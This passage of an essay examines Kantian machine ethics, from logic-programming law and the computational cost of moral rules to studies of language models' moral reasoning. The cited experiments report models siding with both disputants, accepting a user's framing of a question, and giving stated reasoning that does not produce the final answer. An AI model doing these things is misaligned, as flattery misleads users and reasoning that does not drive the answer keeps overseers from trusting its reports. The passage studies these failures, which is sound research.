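The example shows clearly how a program can expose a conflict without silently resolving it, but it is less convincing as a model of the law. Courts usually define murder as an *unlawful* killing, so killing in self-defence isn't murder, and the conflict arises partly because the program's definition omits that word. The printed definition also doesn't require the victim to be a person. If the facts include malice and a person anywhere, the program classifies any killing as murder, including the killing of a wasp. A programmer could easily fix this,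 but she would have to notice it first, because the program only works out what follows from its definitions.

Wright also worries that with default rules, a preference elsewhere in the program may hide a contradiction between two rules without removing it from the text of the law. She suggests that logics of belief revision may be better because they require people to rewrite the rules openly.

### When the law is unjust or silent

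Suppose a city forbids robots to deliver medicine to members of a religious minority. Wright requires machines to follow the law of a *legitimate* state. This handles the case better than requiring them to follow every statute, which would make the robot obey the ban. For Kant, a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly consent to it, such as a law that reserves ruling rank for a hereditary class. The minority could hardly consent to the city's ban, so the robot has no duty to respect it.

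But answer set programming can't apply this consent test, because the program takes the laws as input. If the programmer applies it, the result again depends on her private judgment, at the point where a mistake does most harm. The test is also so lenient that many foolish or harsh laws would pass. According to a passage that Wright quotes, people have a duty to consider a law just if they could possibly agree to it.

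A different difficulty arises when the law doesn't require anyone to help. Suppose the robot is delivering a pizza under an enforceable contract and passes an injured cyclist. Delivering the pizza is a duty of right and helping her is only a duty of virtue, so the robot should apparently drive on. Wright could reply that legislators ought to require robots to help, but the problem remains until they do. When discussing perjury, she admits that ethical reasons might in theory outweigh even a strict legal duty. This makes her view more humane, but it means a program can no longer assume that legal duties always take priority.

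The law can also leave it unclear which of two legal duties takes priority. Wright thinks a trolley driver who must kill either one person or five may be in this position, because American law is unsettled on whether necessity can excuse a killing. She compares the driver's obligations to dividing zero by zero, where any answer fits the definition equally well. On this view, the program can't treat either choice as permitted by default, and it needs a ruling.

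When a trolley is out of control, there is no time to ask legislators which duty should prevail. In the 2022 version, Wright suggests falling back on the ethical principle of violating as few rights as possible, though she also doubts that justice allows anyone to violate one person's rights to protect five. Consulting legislators is more practical if programmers run imagined accidents in advance and ask about the ones the program can't resolve.

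Even where the law is settled, legislators may not have considered whom a self-driving car should hit. Wright describes five people illegally crossing a motorway in front of a self-driving car, which can avoid them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. She expects manufacturers to make the car swerve if they must pay for every death regardless of fault, since one death costs less than five. If the victims' own fault bars compensation, she expects the car to drive on and kill the five. She accepts both outcomes as rightful. Schmidt would forbid the swerve whatever the law on compensation. Laws often differ between states, but here the manufacturer, rather than a legislature, has decided whom the car should hit, based on the cost of a lawsuit.

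### How much computation moral rules need

Programmers often assume that applying rules takes less computation than calculating consequences. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) reports good evidence for this from Felix Lindner and colleagues, who studied how hard it is to check whether a plan of action is permissible. For simple duty-based principles, the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the input. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, and checks based on avoiding harm are co-NP-complete. Every known method for problems like these can take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

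Stenseke illustrates the difference with a salad bar. A customer who judges each of 30 ingredients on its own merits makes 30 decisions. If she wants the best combination, she has 1,073,741,823 possible salads to compare, and imagining the taste of one per second would take about 34 years.

Duty-based checks are fast because somebody has already classified the actions and decided which are bad. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives one of Lindner and colleagues' rules, that no action in a plan may be intrinsically bad. The program searches the plan for actions labeled "bad". If it finds lying, it rejects the plan and can cite the lie as the reason. It doesn't work out whether lying is bad or whether a particular statement is a lie.

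Stenseke makes the same point about rules in general. A machine with a complete table of situations and responses could act morally in a single step, but only if it recognised every situation correctly and each response was right whenever its situation came up.

Stenseke also estimates how much computation is needed to follow the Golden Rule, the principle that people should treat others as they would like others to treat them. If a person consults only her own preferences, the number of checks is the number of possible actions times the number of preferences. Consulting everyone else's preferences multiplies that by the number of people. Two actions, five preferences and eight billion people require 80 billion checks, which a computer can handle easily, but finding out what eight billion people prefer is much harder.

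No comparable figure exists for the categorical imperative. Stenseke argues that such general principles presuppose so much about human abilities that analysing how much computation they need would require a computational description of an adult human being. He draws an analogy with game theory, where finding a stable set of strategies that is best for everyone is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The analogy seems weak for the universal-law test, though, because the borrower only has to predict one imagined world, in which everyone acts on her maxim, rather than find the best rule for everyone to follow. Nobody has shown how much computation that prediction would take.

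How much computation a logic needs depends on how much it can express. For many logics of obligation, Stenseke reports that the computation grows exponentially in the worst case, and for part of one logic of agency, no program can always reach an answer. A defeasible deontic logic by Guido Governatori and colleagues is fast, but its obligations can only concern simple statements and their negations. It could represent the robot's duty not to cross, but not Smith's duty to fight *or* do alternative service.

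*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) takes a similar approach, starting with a small logic and extending it only where practical decisions require it. Reasoning in the small logic reduces to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The extended version covers conditional duties and rules about when other rules apply, such as "The ban on crossing lapses when an officer waves you through." Propositional reasoning can be slow in the worst case, but existing software often handles very large problems.

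Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. That matters less than it sounds, because most of the figures describe the worst case, which a delivery robot rarely encounters. Lack of knowledge is the greater obstacle. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke recommends building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

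Wright's method has a version of the salad problem. One of her examples has three rules that might give way, so she can go through the eight combinations by hand. With 30 such rules there are more than a billion. Good software can discard most of them without listing them, but each unrelated conflict that remains doubles the number of answer sets. Ten conflicts like the robot's would produce 1,024 answer sets, more than any judge will read. The program would have to present the ten conflicts separately, so that somebody could settle them one at a time.

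## Whether language models can supply judgment without moral agency

Every program described so far needs a person to turn a situation into maxims, rules or plus and minus signs before it can return a verdict. A language model might do that work, since it takes ordinary English as input and can write a maxim in whatever form a programmer wants. Experiments can show how well it does this, but they couldn't answer some Kantians' objection that a machine can't be a moral agent in Kant's sense.

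### Autonomy and freedom of the will

Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in their chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume, base the objection on autonomy. For Kant, a will is autonomous only if it gives itself the law it follows. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a vacuum cleaner that steers itself is autonomous. A robot gets its principles from its makers, so on this view even a robot that never lies is following someone else's law and isn't a moral agent.

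Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reach the same conclusion with three arguments. The first starts from Kant's example of a merchant who charges every customer, even a child, the same fair price because a good reputation is profitable. His conduct agrees with duty but doesn't come from it. Manna and Nath think machines are always in this position because they can only carry out commands that serve their users' happiness.

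Their second argument is that a categorical imperative becomes hypothetical once somebody codes it, because instructions in a program have the form "if this, then that" and serve some goal. This confuses two kinds of condition. "If the police have closed the pavement, don't cross" isn't hypothetical in Kant's sense, because its condition is about the pavement and not about the robot's goals. The manufacturer may well have installed the rule to please customers, but that motive doesn't make the rule hypothetical either. Parents may teach a child honesty because they want a quiet home, and her duty to be honest doesn't depend on that.

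The third argument concerns freedom. When a man breaks a promise, we say he ought to have kept it, even if his action had earlier causes. Kant thinks this makes sense only if the man's reason could have started a new series of events by itself, a power Kant calls transcendental freedom. Manna and Nath argue that AI systems can never have this freedom because they are deterministic and can't go beyond their initial programming.

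Determinism is weak evidence that machines lack freedom, because Kant thought that human actions, as events we can observe, also follow from earlier causes. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he says that with enough insight into a person's mind we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse, and still call him free. Manna and Nath themselves say that we can feel this freedom but can't establish it by observation. So examining a machine's workings couldn't show that it lacks freedom, just as a brain scan couldn't show that a person has it. Kant credits people with freedom because they are aware of the moral law, and Manna and Nath would do better to argue that we have no comparable reason to credit a machine with it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but randomness doesn't make them free, just as it doesn't make a roulette wheel free.

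Like Schönecker's argument from moral feeling, these arguments concern whether a machine can deserve moral credit. They give no reason to expect its verdicts to be wrong. The merchant's prices are fair whatever his motive, and Manna and Nath accept that machines may sometimes perform better than people.

### Whether anyone may build a Kantian machine

Ryan Tonkens raised a separate problem in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009). He thinks an ethical theory suits a machine only if the theory also permits people to build that machine. He argues that Kant's doesn't, so a machine that applied Kant's ethics consistently would have to conclude that nobody should have made it. A Kantian moral agent has to be rational and free. If a machine were both, it would be an end in itself, and its makers would treat it merely as a means by building it to work for them. They would also want it never to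 do wrong, which is hard to combine with leaving it free.

Jeffrey White replies in a series of papers called *Autonomous Reboot*. He starts from Aristotle and Kant and looks for one account of moral agency that covers both people and machines. He argues that a Kantian machine is possible and that machine ethics needs one.

Even if White is right that such a machine is possible, Tonkens can ask what its makers may do with it. Parents, too, sometimes have a child partly so that somebody will take over the farm, and Kant doesn't conclude that this is wrong. He says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that parents bring a person into the world without her consent, and therefore owe it to her to make her content with her condition. So perhaps the makers of a free machine would wrong it only by how they treated it afterwards, for example by selling it.

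Tonkens's argument doesn't apply to a machine that isn't free, because such a machine isn't an end in itself. But it also isn't a Kantian agent, so its makers need some other reason to call it Kantian.

### Sanwoolu's constrained machine

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that no AI system is a moral agent but argues that it can follow the universal-law test anyway. A small child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it does what honesty requires, though she doesn't yet understand why. We can also say whether a sniffer dog has done its job without morally praising or blaming it. Sanwoolu therefore wants AI systems to be morally constrained but not held morally accountable. Sanwoolu is replying to Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who think that only moral agents can have duties, so deontological standards don't apply to AI systems.

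The reply works for verdicts, but it isn't obvious how to run the universal-law test for something with no will. The borrower's contradiction depends on her wanting money. A chatbot that drafts her letter could test *her* maxim, or a programmer could treat the chatbot's assigned task as its purpose. Either is enough to check for a contradiction in conception. But a machine that never needs help could will that everyone be indifferent to others' needs without contradicting itself, so to rule that out it would have to run the test as if it were human.

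Sanwoolu uses the universal-law formula because the others seem to demand a rational will, and assumes that all the formulas give the same results. Neither reason is strong. The humanity formula protects the people a machine affects, who are persons whether or not the machine has a rational will. And if Wood is right about where Kant's ethical duties come from, Kant's arguments for nearly all of those duties would be unavailable to a machine that didn't use the humanity formula.

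The more ambitious half of the proposal is about judgment. Critics such as Dancy say that Kant's test can't tell anyone which facts belong in a maxim. Sanwoolu answers with Vaccarino Bremner's account of judgment, on which particular cases can lead a person to revise her maxims. Suppose a man has promised Toby 5,000 dollars:

1. He starts from the maxim of always keeping his promises.
2. He notices that he made this promise under duress.
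3. He revises his maxim, so that he may break promises made under duress.
4. He tests the revised maxim, and it passes.

Sanwoolu thinks that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can do something equivalent. When a transformer processes a word, it calculates how much weight to give other words in the text, a step called self-attention. It can use "speak" to interpret "lies" in "Speak no lies", and "down" to interpret "lies" in "He lies down". Sanwoolu argues that a network that puts a word in the right category does what judgment does when it brings a case under a rule.

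This doesn't show that a network can take the second step in Toby's case. A network could identify "lies" as a noun in one sentence without being able to tell whether a given statement is a lie. It may also give a word great weight for purely grammatical reasons. But a network could work quite differently from a human mind and still reliably notice duress. We can't tell from the self-attention mechanism alone whether it does, so someone has to check its answers in many cases.

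Sanwoolu looks at one conversation with Google's Gemini. The question was about Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave his maxim as using an inefficient oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and said this couldn't be universalized. Asked for other possible maxims, it produced three:

- Harry will use whatever appliances he has, however inefficient. Gemini said this probably fails.
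- He will use this oven because he can't afford a better one. This might pass or fail, depending on how one frames it.
- He will use it "this one time" and work toward a more sustainable solution. This is more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu takes the reference to poverty in the second maxim as a sign of sensitivity to context, but the question included nothing about Harry's money. Gemini usefully listed a reason that somebody in his position might have, but finding out whether it was *his* reason would require asking him. The word "inefficient" was also already in the question, so Gemini didn't have to discover that the oven's efficiency might matter. The maxim with the best chance of passing contains "this one time", which closely resembles the one-time exception for oneself that Kant warned about.

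If one act can be described by three maxims that get three different verdicts, a user can pick the maxim whose verdict he likes. Olson's remedy of leaving circumstances out of maxims wouldn't work for Sanwoolu's example of a doctor. A drug may treat a patient's diabetes and still harm her because of another illness, so a maxim about prescribing safely has to take her medical history into account.

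Sanwoolu concedes that Gemini only simulates sensitivity to moral facts and that its reasons were mostly about consequences. Sanwoolu proposes inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The system would watch people who reason as Kantians and learn to form and test maxims as they do. This is difficult because people can behave the same way for different reasons. In Kant's example, an honest merchant and a merely prudent one charge the same prices. The system would therefore need people's reasons as well as their behaviour, and people are often wrong about their own reasons.

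### Forming the maxim

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of moral competence. The weaker sense is the ability to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and judge appropriately in context. The stronger sense also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current language models lack. Sanwoolu's proposal needs only the weaker sense, and researchers have begun to measure parts of it.

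Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether language models can identify the morally important features of a case. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, twelve short moral cases from published research. For comparison, they collected answers from members of the public and kept the best one for each case. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and judged, among other things, which answer better identified those features.

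Four of the six models did significantly better than the human answers at this, and none did significantly worse on any measure. The advantage was modest. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the answer from GPT-4o, the best of the six on this question, to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

But the published cases contained little besides morally relevant facts, whereas someone who finds an injured person in the street has to notice the injury and disregard the day of the week, the light and the person's clothes. So Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts.

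In a later experiment, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results. They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then asked again after adding noise, such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same, according to a numerical measure of similarity in meaning.

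The two results don't contradict each other, because the earlier experiment compared models with people, while the later one compared each model with itself. Kilov and colleagues rely on previous research for the later method's assumption that models do well on the cases without noise. A model that misses the same fact both times still gets a perfect stability score. A list's overall meaning might also change little when it drops one crucial fact, such as that the patient never agreed to the operation. The researchers had another model write the cases and favoured those with the clearest moral vocabulary, which probably makes the relevant features easier to find.

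Both experiments come close to measuring what Herman's rules of moral salience are supposed to supply. But forming a maxim also requires the agent's purpose, and neither experiment tested whether a model could discover a purpose that the text left out.

A model that only reads text also depends on what its user notices and reports. Somebody who types "I promised to look at a car, but there's a cyclist here with a broken leg" has already noticed both grounds of obligation. A person who grew up ignoring his servants' pain may describe his household to a chatbot without mentioning it. A good model might respond with a question about the servants, and in the first of these experiments four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying what further information would help. That is an advantage over a program that accepts whatever its user enters, but the model still can't detect that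 a servant is limping if the user doesn't report it.

### Testing the maxim

*MoReBench* (2025) includes the most direct test of whether models can reason as Kantians. Its main part has 1,000 moral scenarios, and a smaller part has 150, divided equally among five moral theories. For the 30 Kantian scenarios, experts in moral philosophy listed what good reasoning should include or avoid if it followed Kant's theory alone. The prompt gave each model a scenario and a definition of the theory, under which it is immoral to act on a principle that the agent "cannot consistently decide everyone should act on". The definition also included the humanity formula and a list of Kant's main kinds of duty. Another language model then checked the written reasoning against the experts' lists.

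The fourteen models averaged 65.9 per cent on the Kantian scenarios, slightly above their 64.8 per cent for utilitarianism and clearly above their 58.0 per cent for virtue ethics. They included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Trained philosophers scored only about 53 to 55 per cent under the same kind of marking when they wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning about 30 scenarios from the main part. This suggests that 66 per cent is far from a poor mark, but it doesn't show that the models did better than the philosophers, who wrote only about 500 words each and weren't answering the Kantian scenarios.

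These scores show that models can discuss a case in Kantian terms when given the theory. They don't show whether a model found a real contradiction between a maxim and its universal law, because the marking rewards mentioning the right considerations. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "Kantian" even more loosely, defining Kantian evaluation as asking whether an action is intrinsically permissible regardless of its consequences. That definition leaves out the maxim, which distinguishes the borrower's false promise from the son's false promise to his dying father.

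Models did worse where duties compete. The main part of *MoReBench* includes criteria for how a model weighs different considerations and justifies the weights. Individual models satisfied between 26.9 and 65.1 per cent of these, compared with 72.0 to 85.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. Kant offers no scale for ranking grounds of obligation, so it is not surprising that a definition of his theory would give a model little help in weighing them.

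#### Whether verdicts survive rewording

A model that applies a principle should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested models from five families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of differently worded scenarios. Each model gave matching verdicts within at least nine of the ten pairs, whether or not it reasoned at length first. With only ten pairs, the true rate of consistency could be considerably lower.

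The same experiment varied the demographic details of the people in a case. Such details, like the red hair of the bank robber Ignatz MacGillicuddy, usually have no place in a maxim. When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned before answering, a measure of how much its verdicts varied with these details fell from 0.30 to 0.10. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Reasoning therefore seems to have made both models treat like cases more alike.

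Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report much less consistency. They gave three small models four scenarios, each with three differently worded prompts about duties, then translated the answers into logic and checked each pair of answers for conflicts. In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. Seven of the nine pairs conflicted in this scenario, compared with two of 27 across the other three.

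The 78 per cent is probably too high, because the prompts stressed opposite duties and were about opposite acts. One prompt included the claim that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and the question was whether the lie was morally correct. In another, the question was about telling the truth, and the claim was that this puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

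The conflict that Nokhiz and colleagues work through isn't a contradiction either. One of Llama's answers made the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and the other made it depend on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers count this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but both could be true. Both answers mentioned honesty and compassion without quite settling which should prevail, so the problem is more the lack of a verdict than a change in it.

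Language models can be trained to be decisive, but decisiveness isn't the same as good judgment. For *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue 156 conflicts of duty from nineteenth-century novels, each from five moral perspectives, including Kant's. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the arguments it preferred.

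After training, the model was more stable on new cases. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous scenarios changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent. It also used "must" and "should" much more often, but it used Kantian vocabulary slightly less often when it argued as a Kantian, so its language had become firmer without becoming more Kantian.

Its judgment did not improve either. In one test, the model was given everyday quarrels told from each side. It sided with both tellers in 45.3 per cent of cases before training and 44.0 per cent after. This should especially worry a Kantian, because a model that tells each of two flatmates quarrelling over the rent that the other is in the wrong isn't applying any principle that could hold for both. After training, the model also accepted users' framing of their problems slightly more often and did slightly worse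 at matching fables with their morals.

Giving the untrained model four worked examples in the prompt made its verdicts even steadier, with only 2.1 per cent changing. But the model also accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases, up from 5.2 per cent. This matters for the universal-law test because the user's framing often is the maxim being tested. A model that tests whatever maxim it is given will consistently approve a swindler's maxim if he words it well.

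### Acting on the verdict

None of these experiments had a model carry out a decision. About two fifths of the scenarios in *MoReBench* cast the model as an AI system that must make a decision, such as whether to give the students at a chess academy less help, but the model only had to write what it would decide and why.

A programmer also can't assume that the principle a model states in its reasoning is the one that produced its answer. Across the models in *MoReBench*, better reasoning correlated only moderately with better final answers after a correction for length, and hardly at all without it. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the training rewarded only the final answers, which afterwards shared 35 per cent less of their wording with the reasoning. Shared wording is a crude measure, since an answer can follow from reasoning without repeating it.

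Sanwoolu's proposal depends on this last step, because a machine that rejects a maxim and acts on it anyway isn't constrained. Researchers could test all three steps with a system that handles a small firm's letters. They could ask it to write to a bank promising that the firm will repay a loan by June, when accounts in the system's files show that the firm can't. They could then check whether the system reads the accounts, recognises the promise as false and rejects the maxim, and whether it still sends the letter.
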